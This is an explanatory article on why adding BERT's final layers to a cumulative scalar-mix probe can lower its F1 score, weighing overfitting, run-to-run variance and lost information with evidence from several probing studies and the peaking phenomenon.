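# Why adding BERT's last layers can lower a probe's score: overfitting, distracting features and lost information

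## What is a layer probe, and what does it mean to add a layer to it?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to find out what those activations encode. If a probe can classify words as nouns or verbs from a language model's activations, the activations contain some information about part of speech in a form that this kind of classifier can use. A layer probe uses the activations of one layer, or of a chosen set of layers, so that researchers can compare layers at different depths.

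Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, ran such tests on Google's language model BERT, giving their probes access to progressively more of its layers. They noted briefly that the score can drop when the last one or two layers are added, and suggested that a new layer may supply distracting features to which the probe overfits. A drop may seem odd, since one would expect extra input to help or at worst change nothing. The score may drop because the layer has lost information about the label or because the probe has fitted noise. How well an experiment can distinguish these causes depends on how the experimenter added the layer.

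### What BERT's layers put out

BERT is a transformer encoder, a design introduced by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) in *Attention Is All You Need*. The encoder is a stack of layers with identical structure. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer takes in one vector (a list of numbers) per token and outputs one vector per token. Within a layer, self-attention first computes, for each token, a weighted sum of vectors derived from all positions in the text. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. After each of these two steps, the layer adds the step's input to its output and normalises the result, giving $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$, where $x$ is the input and $\mathrm{Sublayer}$ is the step. This addition requires vectors of the same length, so every layer has the same width, and an experimenter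 can add vectors from different layers without converting them first.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, while BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. The input embeddings come before the first layer, and probing studies count them as layer 0. They are non-contextual, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A token therefore has 13 vectors in BERT-base, one for each layer from 0 to 12, and 25 in BERT-large.

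Both models learned from unlabelled text, about 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, through two tasks at once. For the first task, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced 80% of these with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. The model had to predict each original token from the final layer's vector at that position. The second task was to decide whether one stretch of text had followed another in the source, as it did in half the cases. Neither task uses labels for nouns, subjects or any other grammatical category, so whatever the layers encode about grammar is a by-product. Only the final layer's vectors feed the pretraining predictions directly.

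### Why the encoder stays frozen

A probing study measures what BERT learned in pretraining, so Tenney, Das and Pavlick froze the encoder's weights and trained only the classifier on top. In practical use, people normally fine-tune BERT, which means they continue training all its parameters on the new task. If the encoder kept training during a probing study, it could rearrange its representations to suit the probing task, and the score would then reflect what BERT can learn from that task.

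*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) had set the pattern by probing image-recognition networks. Each probe takes the vector $h$ from one layer and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and the softmax turns the results into probabilities that sum to one. Alain and Bengio compared the probes to thermometers because they take measurements throughout the network without affecting it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell almost without interruption, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they tabulated. But ResNet-50 was trained to predict the same labels as the probes, whereas BERT is trained to predict missing words, so we have less reason to expect BERT's last layer to be the best one for identifying parts of speech.

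Unlike a thermometer, a probe learns from examples. Its score depends on the frozen activations, the form of the classifier and the labelled data, so a change in score can come from any of the three.

### Edge probing

The probes in the BERT study use a format called edge probing. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) devised it in *What do you learn from context?* so that very different linguistic tasks could share one classifier and one metric. Each example is a sentence with one or two marked spans and a label to predict. The classifier receives only the vectors of the tokens inside the spans. In "Atmosphere is always fun", a probe that must name the grammatical relation between "Atmosphere" and "fun" gets no vectors for "is" and "always". It can use information about the rest of the sentence only if the encoder has put that information into the vectors of the two marked words.

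The classifier first passes each vector through a learned projection. It then pools the vectors of a span into one, again with learned weights, and feeds the result (or the two results side by side, where there are two spans) to a small two-layer network. For every possible label this network gives a separate probability that the label applies. Tenney, Das and Pavlick used eight tasks from the suite:

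| Task | Marked spans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | one word | "brand" → noun |
| Constituents | one phrase | "is a global brand" → verb phrase |
| Dependencies | a word and its syntactic head | "Atmosphere", "fun" → nominal subject |
| Entities | one name | "Disney" → organisation |
| Semantic roles | a predicate and an argument | "pushed", "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" → agent |
| Semantic proto-roles | a predicate and an argument | the same pair → finer attributes, such as whether Mary was aware of the act |
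| Coreference | two mentions | "Disney", "it" → same entity |
| Relations | two mentions | "burst", "pressure" → cause and effect |

The common metric is micro-averaged F1. Precision ($P$) is the share of the probe's assigned labels that are right, recall ($R$) is the share of the true labels that it found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. If a probe assigns 100 labels, 90 of them right, and the data contain 120 true labels, precision is 0.90, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.82. Micro-averaging pools all the decisions before computing the score, so frequent labels weigh more than rare ones.

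### Overfitting and held-out data

A classifier overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training examples as well as patterns that hold in general. For example, the nouns in a training set might happen to have slightly higher values in the 500th position of their vectors. A probe that uses this coincidence will be more accurate on the training sentences but less accurate on others. To detect overfitting, researchers test the classifier on labelled examples they have set aside. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) defines a test set as data used neither to fit the classifier's parameters nor to choose its settings, which is the strict sense of *held-out* data.

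The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training data and performance on new data. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) writes it as $|R(f) - \hat{R}_n(f)|$, where $f$ is the classifier, $\hat{R}_n(f)$ is its average error on the $n$ training examples, and $R(f)$ is its expected error over the population the examples come from. Researchers can't measure $R(f)$ directly, so they estimate it from the score on held-out data. For example, a probe with an F1 of 99 on its training sentences and 93 on held-out ones has a gap of about 6 points. A gap usually remains even when both sets come from the same source, and it vanishes only in the limit of infinite data.

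Overfitting is an old concern with probes. Alain and Bengio cautioned that a probe with too many input features may overfit, and pointed out that very large networks can fit even random labels, in which case a probe's measurements would mean nothing. When a probe overfits as its input grows, its training score holds or rises while its held-out score falls. Detecting this requires both scores, but layer-by-layer studies commonly plot only the held-out one.

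Tenney, Das and Pavlick report the F1 scores in their BERT study on development sets. Their training procedure, taken from Tenney, Xia and colleagues, uses a validation set to decide when to lower the learning rate and when to stop training. If the development and validation sets are the same, as usual practice would suggest, the probe's weights were not fitted to the examples used for scoring, but those examples did influence the learning rate and the stopping point.

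### Three ways to add a layer

The simplest comparison uses single-layer probes. The experimenter gives one probe the vectors of layer $\ell-1$ and another those of layer $\ell$, then compares their scores. This moves the probe up a layer without adding one, since the second probe does not receive the vectors of layer $\ell-1$. Its score may be lower because layer $\ell$ holds less information about the label, or holds it in a form that the classifier cannot easily use.

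Tenney, Das and Pavlick rejected this design for their purpose, on the ground that information about a span may be spread over several layers and that the encoder may discard some of it higher up. They used the *scalar mix*, a weighted sum of layers that Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, had introduced for an earlier language model, ELMo:

$$\mathbf{h}_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \Big( s_\tau^{(0)}\, \mathbf{h}_i^{(0)} + s_\tau^{(1)}\, \mathbf{h}_i^{(1)} + \dots + s_\tau^{(L)}\, \mathbf{h}_i^{(L)} \Big), \qquad s_\tau^{(\ell)} = \frac{\exp\big(a_\tau^{(\ell)}\big)}{\sum_{k=0}^{L} \exp\big(a_\tau^{(k)}\big)}$$

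Here $i$ is the position of a token, $\tau$ is the task (part of speech, say), $\ell$ is the number of a layer and $L$ is the number of the highest layer in the mix. $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ is layer $\ell$'s output vector for token $i$. Each layer has one number, $a_\tau^{(\ell)}$, and the softmax on the right turns these numbers into positive weights $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ that sum to one. The factor $\gamma_\tau$ scales the result. Training sets the $a$'s and $\gamma_\tau$ together with the rest of the probe, which receives only the mixed vector $\mathbf{h}_{i,\tau}$.

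A cumulative probe up to layer $\ell$, written $P_\tau^{(\ell)}$, is a probe whose mix contains the layers 0 to $\ell$ and no others. Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained a series of them, from $P_\tau^{(0)}$, which has only the embeddings, to $P_\tau^{(L)}$, which has the whole model. The differential score of layer $\ell$ is the gain from admitting it:

$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell)}\big) - \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

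where Score is the F1 on the evaluation data. A negative value is the drop in question. Because the two terms belong to two separately trained classifiers, chance differences between training runs enter the subtraction too.

To sum up a task in one number, the study averages the layers with the differential scores as weights and calls the result the expected layer:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}$$

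The numerator multiplies each layer's number by the gain at that layer. The intermediate scores cancel in the denominator, leaving the full probe's score minus that of the embeddings alone. The result is roughly the layer at which the probe first gets a typical example right, counting only examples that need context and that the full probe gets right. It is only a pseudo-expectation, as noted in the study, because F1 is not an average over examples. Negative gains make it even less like a true expectation. In an invented four-layer model with cumulative scores of 80 for the embeddings alone, then 88, 92, 94 and 93, the gains are 8, 4, 2 and −1, and the expected layer is 18/13, or about 1.4. If the last layer had changed nothing, it would have been 22/14, or about 1.6, so a drop at the last layer makes the whole task appear to belong to lower layers.

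The mixing weights are a second way to rank layers, but they are fitted only to the training data. A layer can get a high weight because it helps the probe fit the training sentences, even if it doesn't help on new ones.

A fall in score means different things for single-layer and cumulative probes. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, trained both kinds at every layer of a Dutch and a multilingual BERT. They took a fall in the single-layer score as a sign that the model had lost some information or made it less accessible. They argued that the cumulative score should ideally never fall, because the probe can still use the lower layers, and they took a fall there as a hint of overfitting. At some layers the single-layer score fell while the cumulative score rose, so a layer could do worse than the previous one on its own and still improve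 the probe when added to the earlier layers.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick write that each cumulative probe has access to strictly more information than the last. This is true of the layers that go into the mix, but the mix produces a single sum, and the parts of a sum generally can't be recovered from it, just as 7 may be 3 + 4 or 5 + 2.

Concatenation places the vectors of two or more layers end to end instead of summing them, so the probe receives every number from every layer separately. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) joined a baseline vector, such as the word embedding, to the vector of a higher layer. They compared a probe given this input with one given the baseline and a block of zeros. The zeros keep the two inputs equally wide, but Hewitt and colleagues note that any other constant, or a probe on the baseline alone, would also work.

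| | Single-layer probe | Scalar mix | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the lower layers | they drop out | they enter a sum with the new layer | they stay, side by side with it |
| Input width, BERT-base | 768 | 768 | 1,536 for two layers, 9,984 for all 13 |
| Input width, BERT-large | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 for two layers, 25,600 for all 25 |
| Can the probe ignore the new layer? | no | almost: its weight can approach zero but not reach it | yes, by giving it zero weights |

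Concatenating another layer adds 768 or 1,024 numbers to the probe's input, each with its own weights, whereas adding a layer to a scalar mix leaves the input the same size and adds only one adjustable number. Tenney, Xia and colleagues found that a scalar mix over all of BERT-base's layers averaged 86.3 F1 across their tasks, against 84.8 for a concatenation. However, the concatenation included only the embeddings and the top layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of input size.

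Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported the drop for scalar-mix probes, whose input is as wide with 24 layers as with one. If those probes overfitted, it was because the content of the mixed vector changed, not because they had more input dimensions.

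## What is the evidence that BERT's last layers lower a probe's score?

The claim comes from a single footnote by Tenney and colleagues to their remark that a cumulative probe's F1 score generally rises as the probe receives more layers. In the footnote, they don't name the tasks on which the score drops or say by how much.

### What stands behind the footnote

The footnote cites a set of bar charts for BERT-large, one per task, in which Tenney and colleagues plotted each layer's differential score next to its mixing weight. A bar below zero means the score fell when the probe received that layer. An appendix repeats the charts beside a matching set for BERT-base.

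The bars are not labelled with values, and their heights are not in F1 points, since Tenney and colleagues normalised them separately for each task. A loss of 0.2 points would be 2% of the total gain in a task where BERT's layers add 10 points to the embeddings' score, but 0.5% in a task where they add 40. Bars of equal height in different tasks can therefore represent very different losses.

One could roughly convert the bars back into F1 points. The study gives the F1 of the embeddings-only probe and of the full probe for every task, and the difference between them equals the sum of all the layers' gains. Multiplying this difference by a bar's share of the summed bars gives that layer's gain in points. Tenney and colleagues mention that 89% of part-of-speech tags are already correct at layer 0, so the layers above it can add at most 11 points in total. In many tasks, the largest gains come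 in the first few layers. For part of speech, a drop near the top of the network is therefore likely to be a fraction of a point.

Tenney and colleagues report that relations and semantic proto-roles keep improving up to the highest layers, and that entity labelling also gains from the higher layers. The late drops are therefore more likely to be in parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, although "up to the highest layers" doesn't rule out a dip at layer 24 in the other three tasks. The study also found that the highest mixing weights fall on or just after the last layers that still improve the score. In BERT-large, these weights are mostly between layers 9 and 20, which suggests that the last few layers add little or nothing for many tasks.

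The study does not include absolute scores for the intermediate layers, repeated training runs or error bars. It also does not test the overfitting explanation, which would require the probes' training scores or a comparison with smaller or more strongly regularised probes. Tenney and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and in the footnote they present overfitting as something that can happen.

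### How a late drop shifts the expected layer

A small drop at the top can still affect the study's main result, the order in which BERT handles the tasks. That order rests partly on the expected layer, which a drop at the top pulls down. Let $D$ be the total gain before the drop, $E$ the expected layer computed from those gains, and $d$ the number of points lost at layer $L$. The new expected layer is

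$$E' = E - \frac{d\,(L - E)}{D - d}$$

so the shift grows with the distance between the drop and the layers where most of the gains occur. In a 24-layer model the shift can be large. Suppose the layers add 10 points in all and the expected layer is 5. A loss of half a point at layer 24 lowers it by a whole layer, to 4, whereas the same loss at layer 6 lowers it by only 0.05.

If the late drops occur mainly in the syntactic tasks, they lower the expected layers of those tasks and leave those of the semantic tasks unchanged. Part of the gap between the two groups would then come from losses in the last layers, not from where BERT first makes the information usable. The size of that part can't be calculated from the published figures.

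Niu, Lu and Penn made a related objection in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022). They called the expected layer "more of a layer torque", after the turning force that grows with distance from a pivot, and argued against using layer numbers as weights because the numbers give only an order. They also compared the study's two summary measures with the traditional order of the tasks. The expected layer followed that order very closely (a correlation of 0.93), while the average layer according to the mixing weights followed it only weakly (0.32, which with eight tasks is not distinguishable from zero). The two measures differ in several ways, so drops at the top need not explain the gap, but such drops can distort only the expected layer.

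### Are the drops "prevalent and substantial"?

Niu and colleagues described the drops in the 2019 bar charts as "prevalent and substantial". They had only the published bars to work from and did not retrain the probes. Readers can check how common the drops are by counting the bars below zero, but the size of the drops is harder to judge because the bars have no scale.

For each task, they ranked the 24 gains charted for BERT-large from largest to smallest and correlated the ranks with depth, using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that the large gains come early and the small or negative ones late. Part of speech had the highest value, 0.66, followed by dependencies at 0.49, and relations had the lowest, 0.26. This fits the impression that the top layers contribute least to the syntactic tasks. But because the correlation uses only ranks, it can't show whether a top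 layer raised the score slightly or lowered it.

Niu and colleagues' main argument is that if a probe's score measured only the information the layers contain about the label, adding a layer should never lower it. Since scores do fall, they conclude that the score reflects both the information in the layers and the classifier's ability to generalise, and that the two are hard to separate. They accept that distracting features may cause the falls. By the same reasoning, an added layer may raise the score by helping the classifier generalise better, even if it adds no new information about the label.

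The 2019 differential scores are actual differences in F1 between layers, although Niu and colleagues claim they are not because they are learned. Tenney and colleagues define the score as this difference and state that it comes entirely from the evaluation data. Niu and colleagues print the same formula earlier in their paper. The mixing weights shown in the same charts are learned, and normalisation changes the scale of the bars, but each bar still has the same sign as the actual difference in F1.

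Attention weights, the learned weights with which a probe combines its inputs, can probably overfit, because training fits them to the training examples, just as it fits the mixing weights of the 2019 probes. Niu and colleagues believe that attention weights don't overfit, which is partly why they prefer to look at them.

Their own experiments show how much a probe can depend on its random seed, the number that sets its starting weights and other random parts of training. They built a probe called GridLoc, which learns separate weights for layers and for word positions in each sentence, and trained it on BERT-base with 20 seeds per task. In a task that asks whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, they recorded which layer received the most weight in each test sentence. With one seed, this layer had a standard deviation of 2.16 layers across sentences, and many sentences clustered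 at layer 12. With another seed, the standard deviation was 0.78 and there was no cluster at layer 12. These are weights, not scores, and GridLoc is a different probe from the 2019 one, so the result doesn't show how much the 2019 scores would vary. But it suggests that a single run per layer is weak evidence, especially for the last layer.

### How large a drop could chance produce?

Every bar in the 2019 charts is the difference between the scores of two separately trained probes. If a probe's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across runs, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about 1.4 times as much. Neighbouring bars also share a probe. If the run at layer 23 scores low by chance, the bar for layer 23 will be too low and the bar for layer 24 too high, so a dip followed by a recovery may be a single bad run. A bad run at layer 24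 can't be spotted this way because no bar follows it.

If BERT's last two layers neither helped nor harmed the probe, chance alone would put about eight of their 16 bars (two for each of the eight tasks) below zero. A few negative bars therefore don't show by themselves that the layers do harm. To show that, clearly more than half the bars would have to be negative, or the drops would have to be larger than the variation between runs.

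The limited number of test examples is another source of error. When a probe labels a share $p$ of $n$ independent examples correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 0.13 points for 100,000. F1 is not a simple proportion, but its error is similar in size. The Dutch study by de Vries and colleagues gives its test set sizes, so we can apply the formula to its probes. The best coreference probe was 72.9% accurate on 17,720 examples, which gives a standard error of 0.33 points. For entity recognition, with 99.1% accuracy on 38,488 examples, the standard error is 0.05 points.

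These figures are too pessimistic for comparing two probes on the same examples, because most examples are easy for both and cancel out. The difference in score depends only on the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are $m$ of these among $n$ examples, the standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{m}/n$. If two neighbouring cumulative probes differed on 200 of the 11,581 words in one of the part-of-speech test sets, the standard error would be 0.12 points, and a drop would have to reach about 0.24 points, or 28 words, to stand out from sampling error. Words in the same sentence are not independent, so the true threshold is somewhat higher. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

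### Drops in other cumulative and paired probes

De Vries and colleagues come closest to repeating the 2019 experiment. They tested cumulative probes on two 12-layer models, using four tasks in six datasets. Accuracy stopped improving in the last layers, and adding a later layer sometimes lowered it. These drops mostly occurred at layers where the full probe's mixing weights were falling. De Vries and colleagues think the probe should have given these layers even less weight, to reduce their effect on the predictions.

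The researchers did not test whether overfitting caused the drops in accuracy, but they did take steps to prevent it. During training they randomly switched off 20% of the probes' inputs, penalised large weights, and stopped once the validation loss no longer fell. The study reports no repeated runs and shows the differences between layers only as bars, so the drops may not be reproducible. The mixing weights seem to be, because they had nearly the same profile on two corpora of different genres.

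Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, dealt with the seed problem by averaging ten runs. They measured the gain from layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathrm{LCP}_\ell = \mathrm{Acc}\big([\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)};\,\mathbf{h}^{(\ell-1)}]\big) - \mathrm{Acc}\big(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

where Acc is the probe's accuracy and the square brackets mean that the two layers' vectors stand end to end. They called this local conditional probing, since it adapts conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, to neighbouring layers. The probe has no access to any layer below $\ell-1$.

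Their probe was a small network with 64 hidden units, trained on data from 1,000 sentences. They applied it to seven 12-layer BERT models, one each for English, Czech, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. In part-of-speech tagging, they scored words that carry their most frequent tag separately from words that don't, such as "run" used as a noun if it is more often a verb. In the other pair of tasks, the probe predicted how far away a word's syntactic parent or grandparent is in the sentence.

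Most of the gain came from the first three of the 12 layers. On average over the seven models, layers 1 to 3 accounted for 76% of the positive gains for words with their usual tag, 77% for words with an unusual tag, 67% for parents and 61% for grandparents. This agrees with the 2019 finding that most gains come early. It also means the last layers' gains were so small that a little noise could turn them negative.

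However, these percentages cannot show a drop, because Kunz and Kuhlmann replaced every negative gain with zero before computing them. A layer that lowers the probe's score by two points therefore counts the same as one that leaves it unchanged. They acknowledge that the measure does not account for losses. The paper shows the unadjusted gains only in plots. For some models, including the Czech and Turkish ones, the axes of these plots extend below zero, which suggests that the longer input sometimes lowered the average accuracy.

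Adding a layer can also fail to help at the bottom of the network. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, the share of layer 1 is 0.00, so adding the first layer to the embeddings brought no measurable gain and may have lowered the accuracy. This happened for words with their usual tag in German and Turkish, for parents in Hebrew and Turkish, and for grandparents in Hebrew. An explanation that relies only on special properties of the last layers would not cover these cases.

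Results also differed among the seven models. For words with an unusual tag, single-layer accuracy peaked at layer 4 in the Finnish model and at layer 11 in the German one. The models differ in language, training data and some details of training, so Kunz and Kuhlmann did not try to explain the differences in results. A drop in the last two layers of one English model may not occur in another BERT.

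### Single layers fall at the top, but mixes mostly hold up

The most detailed published scores come from Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*. They trained linear probes on every layer of BERT-base, BERT-large and several other models, and on a scalar mix of all the layers in each model. They report 21 columns of scores for seventeen tasks, because some tasks have more than one dataset or set of labels. The table gives five of these columns.

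| Task | Model | Best single layer | Last layer alone | Mix of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (news text) | BERT-base | 96.95 (layer 6) | 96.09 | 97.02 |
| | BERT-large | 96.73 (layers 13 and 14) | 92.60 | 97.17 |
| Phrase chunking | BERT-base | 92.64 (layer 7) | 89.38 | 92.96 |
| | BERT-large | 93.64 (layer 14) | 83.30 | 93.59 |
| Named entities | BERT-base | 82.71 (layer 9) | 80.64 | 82.43 |
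| | BERT-large | 84.44 (layer 17) | 74.83 | 84.98 |
| Coreference | BERT-base | 76.88 (layer 11) | 76.78 | 77.88 |
| | BERT-large | 81.14 (layer 21) | 79.35 | 81.16 |
| Function of a preposition | BERT-base | 87.94 (layer 8) | 84.65 | 85.96 |
| | BERT-large | 90.13 (layer 16) | 78.73 | 87.06 |

Single-layer probes almost certainly do worse at the top of BERT. In both models, the last layer scored lower than the layer just below it in 20 of the 21 columns. If each column were an independent coin toss, the last layer would score lower in at least 20 of 21 about once in 100,000 tries. The columns are not independent, since several use the same sentences, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The decline is also steep in BERT-large, where part-of-speech accuracy fell from 96.10 at layer 20 to 92.60 at layer 24, and the chunking score fell from 90.78 to 83.30.

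BERT-large's last layer alone scored 92.60 for part of speech, but the mix of all the layers scored 97.17, more than any single layer. In each of the two BERT models, the mix beat the best single layer in 14 of the 21 columns. Any harm the last layers did inside a mix was usually too small to cancel the benefit of combining layers. The footnote's claim is about whether a mix that stopped at layer 22 would do better than a mix of all the layers. These scores do not show this, because Liu and colleagues mixed either all the layers or none.

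In the other seven columns, the mix scored below the best single layer, even though it gave the probe access to more layers. Most of the shortfalls are small, and in BERT-large five of the seven are under 0.3 points. The comparison also favours the single layer, because picking the best of 25 scores partly selects for luck, while the mix has only one score.

The largest shortfall, 3.07 points, is in classifying the function of prepositions, such as whether "at" marks a time or a place. All the preposition scores are multiples of 1/456, which implies an evaluation set of 456 prepositions. The gap between BERT-large's mix and its layer 16 is therefore 14 prepositions, and the standard error of a 90% score on so few examples is about 1.4 points. The only column in which the last layer beat the one below it also concerns prepositions, and the difference in both models is three words. The shortfall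 in identifying the parts joined by "and" or "or" is more convincing. The mix scored 45.94 and layer 17 scored 47.76, a gap of 1.82 points, but Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for this task.

ELMo, the older language model for which the scalar mix was invented, shows the problem more often. It has three layers, a context-free one at the bottom and two recurrent ones, which process the words one after another. In the tables of Liu and colleagues, the third layer scored below the second in 20 of 21 columns, and a mix of all three scored below the best single layer in 13 and tied with it in one. For labels of grammatical relations in web text, for instance, the second layer scored 93.01 and the mix 91.69. Either the bottom layer or the third could be responsible, since the mix includes both. Liu and colleagues tested another version of ELMo, trained on the same text, with a six-layer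 transformer in place of the recurrent layers. Its mix scored below the best single layer in only six columns, about as often as BERT's, so the results for the recurrent ELMo may be weak evidence about BERT.

Einolghozati, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Semantic Parsing for Task Oriented Dialog*, offer a little evidence from outside probing. They fed ELMo's layers to a parser that turns requests such as "How far is the coffee shop" into nested commands. The whole parse was correct for 83.93% of requests with the first layer, 83.08% with the last, 83.76% with a learned weighted sum of all the layers and 83.70% with all the layers concatenated. Both combinations scored below the first layer alone, but by at most 0.23 points. If the figures refer to the 8,191 test requests, that is about 19 requests, and the paper reports no repeated runs for this comparison.

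Devlin and colleagues made a similar comparison for named entities in the original BERT paper. They kept BERT-base frozen and trained a recurrent classifier on various combinations of its layers. On the development set, the last layer alone gave an F1 of 94.9 and the second-to-last gave 95.6, so single-layer scores again fell at the top. A weighted sum of the last four layers reached 95.9, and a weighted sum of all 12 reached 95.5. Here too the score fell when the sum included more layers, but the added layers were the lower eight.

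## How can a probe that sees more do worse?

A cumulative probe up to layer 24 can behave almost exactly like the one that stops at layer 23 if the new layer's weight is close to zero, the other weights keep their old proportions and the scaling factor $\gamma$ is slightly higher to compensate. The larger probe can therefore match any score the smaller one reaches. If it scores lower, training probably didn't find the best available parameters.

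### The best possible probe and the trained probe

The error of a trained probe has two parts. One is the lowest error that any probe of its form could reach, and the other is the extra error that comes from having to learn from a limited set of examples. Let $R(f)$ be, as before, the expected error of a classifier $f$ on new examples. Write $R^*_\ell$ for the lowest error that a cumulative probe up to layer $\ell$ can reach or approach, $\hat f_\ell$ for the probe that training actually produces, and $E_\ell = R(\hat f_\ell) - R^*_\ell$ for the learning error. Adding layer $\ell$ then changes the expected error by

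$$R(\hat f_\ell) - R(\hat f_{\ell-1}) = \underbrace{\big(R^*_\ell - R^*_{\ell-1}\big)}_{\text{never above zero}} + \big(E_\ell - E_{\ell-1}\big)$$

Suppose that without the new layer, the best possible probe has an error rate of 4.0% and the trained probe has one of 5.0%. With the new layer, those rates might be 3.8% and 5.2%. The layer has added useful information, but the learning error, which is the gap between the two probes, has grown from 1.0 to 1.4 points, so the trained probe's score falls.

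Lost information in the new layer therefore can't by itself make a cumulative probe worse, as it can a single-layer probe.

The learning error has several sources. Training fits the probe to the training examples, and the setting that fits them best is generally not the one that works best for the whole population. Training may also stop before it reaches the setting that best fits the examples.

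A less obvious cause is that researchers train edge probes on one measure and score them on another. Training minimises cross-entropy, where the loss for each decision is $-\ln p$ and $p$ is the probability the probe gave to the right answer. F1 depends only on whether each probability fell on the right side of a threshold. Suppose a probe makes three yes-or-no decisions with a threshold of 0.5. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 each time, it gets all three right, with an average loss of 0.51. If it gives 0.95, 0.95 and 0.45 instead, it gets one wrong, but its average loss is 0.30. A new layer that moved the probe from the first pattern to the second would improve the loss but lower the score.

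### The peaking phenomenon

Pattern-recognition researchers knew long before BERT that adding features can make a classifier worse. With a fixed number of training examples, its error on new examples may fall at first and then rise as features are added, which they call the peaking phenomenon. Hughes described it in 1968 by plotting a classifier's average accuracy against the complexity of its measurements, with a separate curve for each training set size. According to *hughes phenomenon*, an article on the pattern-recognition website 37steps, the curves rise to a maximum and then fall. The article also criticises his way of estimating probabilities, which made the curves wiggle after the peak instead of settling steadily.

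G. V. Trunk published a simpler example in 1979. It has two equally common classes, and every feature is normally distributed with variance 1, independently of the others. The $i$-th feature has a mean of $m_i = 1/\sqrt{i}$ in one class and $-m_i$ in the other. The first feature, with means of 1 and −1, separates the classes fairly well. The hundredth has means of only 0.1 and −0.1, so a classifier that used it alone would be wrong 46% of the time. But no feature is useless, and even the thousandth does slightly better than a coin toss.

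If we know the means, the best rule multiplies each feature by its $m_i$, adds up the products and chooses the class according to the sign of the sum. With $d$ features its error is

$$\Phi\big(-\sqrt{S}\big), \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{1}{i}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. $S$ grows without limit, so the error goes to zero as features accumulate.

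Now suppose we have to estimate the means from $n$ labelled examples. Each estimate is off by a random amount with variance $1/n$. For an example of the first class, the weighted sum still averages $S$, but its variance is now $(1+1/n)S + d/n$, and the error becomes approximately

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{S}{\sqrt{(1+\tfrac{1}{n})\,S + \tfrac{d}{n}}}\right)$$

A new feature adds $1/d$ to $S$ and about $1/n$ to the variance. The first amount shrinks as $d$ grows, but the second doesn't.

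| Number of features | Error with known means | Error with means estimated from 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| 22 | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24% |

With ten training examples, the error is lowest at about 22 features. Each estimated mean is typically off by about 0.32, which is more than the true mean of any feature after the tenth. For the hundredth feature, the estimate has the wrong sign in 38% of training sets, and the classifier then counts evidence for one class as evidence for the other. As the number of features $d$ increases, $S$ grows only like $\log d$ while the noise grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so the error rises towards 50%. With more training examples, the error reaches its minimum at a larger number of features. With 1,000 examples, the error at 1,000 features is only 0.5%.

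37steps' *trunks example*, an article on the same website, compares three classifiers on Trunk's problem, with 25 training examples per class. All three improved and then got worse as features were added. The simplest, which estimates only the class means, beat the other two throughout. Fisher's linear discriminant, one of those two, also depends on correlations between features. The features in this problem are uncorrelated, but they can appear correlated by chance in a small sample.

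Trunk's curve depends on the order of the features, though. In the same article, the peak disappeared when the features were added in random order or in order of their measured usefulness. It also disappeared when the weaker features had a smaller variance, which gave them very little weight. A cumulative probe receives BERT's layers in a fixed order, so it is comparable to Trunk's case only if the last layers are also the least useful for the task.

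### One more weight, not a thousand more features

A more basic difference between a scalar mix and Trunk's classifier is that the mix gains only one number to learn with each added layer. According to O'Reilly's *The Peaking Phenomenon*, a section of a pattern-recognition textbook, a linear classifier with $l$ features has $l+1$ unknown numbers and needs more than $l+1$ training examples to estimate them well. *On Training Sample Size and Complexity of Artificial Neural Net Classifier* (Jain and Raudys, 1992) also discusses peaking in neural networks, where extra neurons, like extra features, give the classifier more numbers to learn and can have the same effect.

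In the edge-probing design of Tenney and colleagues, adding layer 24 of BERT-large gives the probe one more adjustable number, the layer's mixing weight. That is very little next to what the probe already has. The classifier first projects the mixed vector down to 256 numbers, and this projection alone has 262,400 adjustable numbers for each span.

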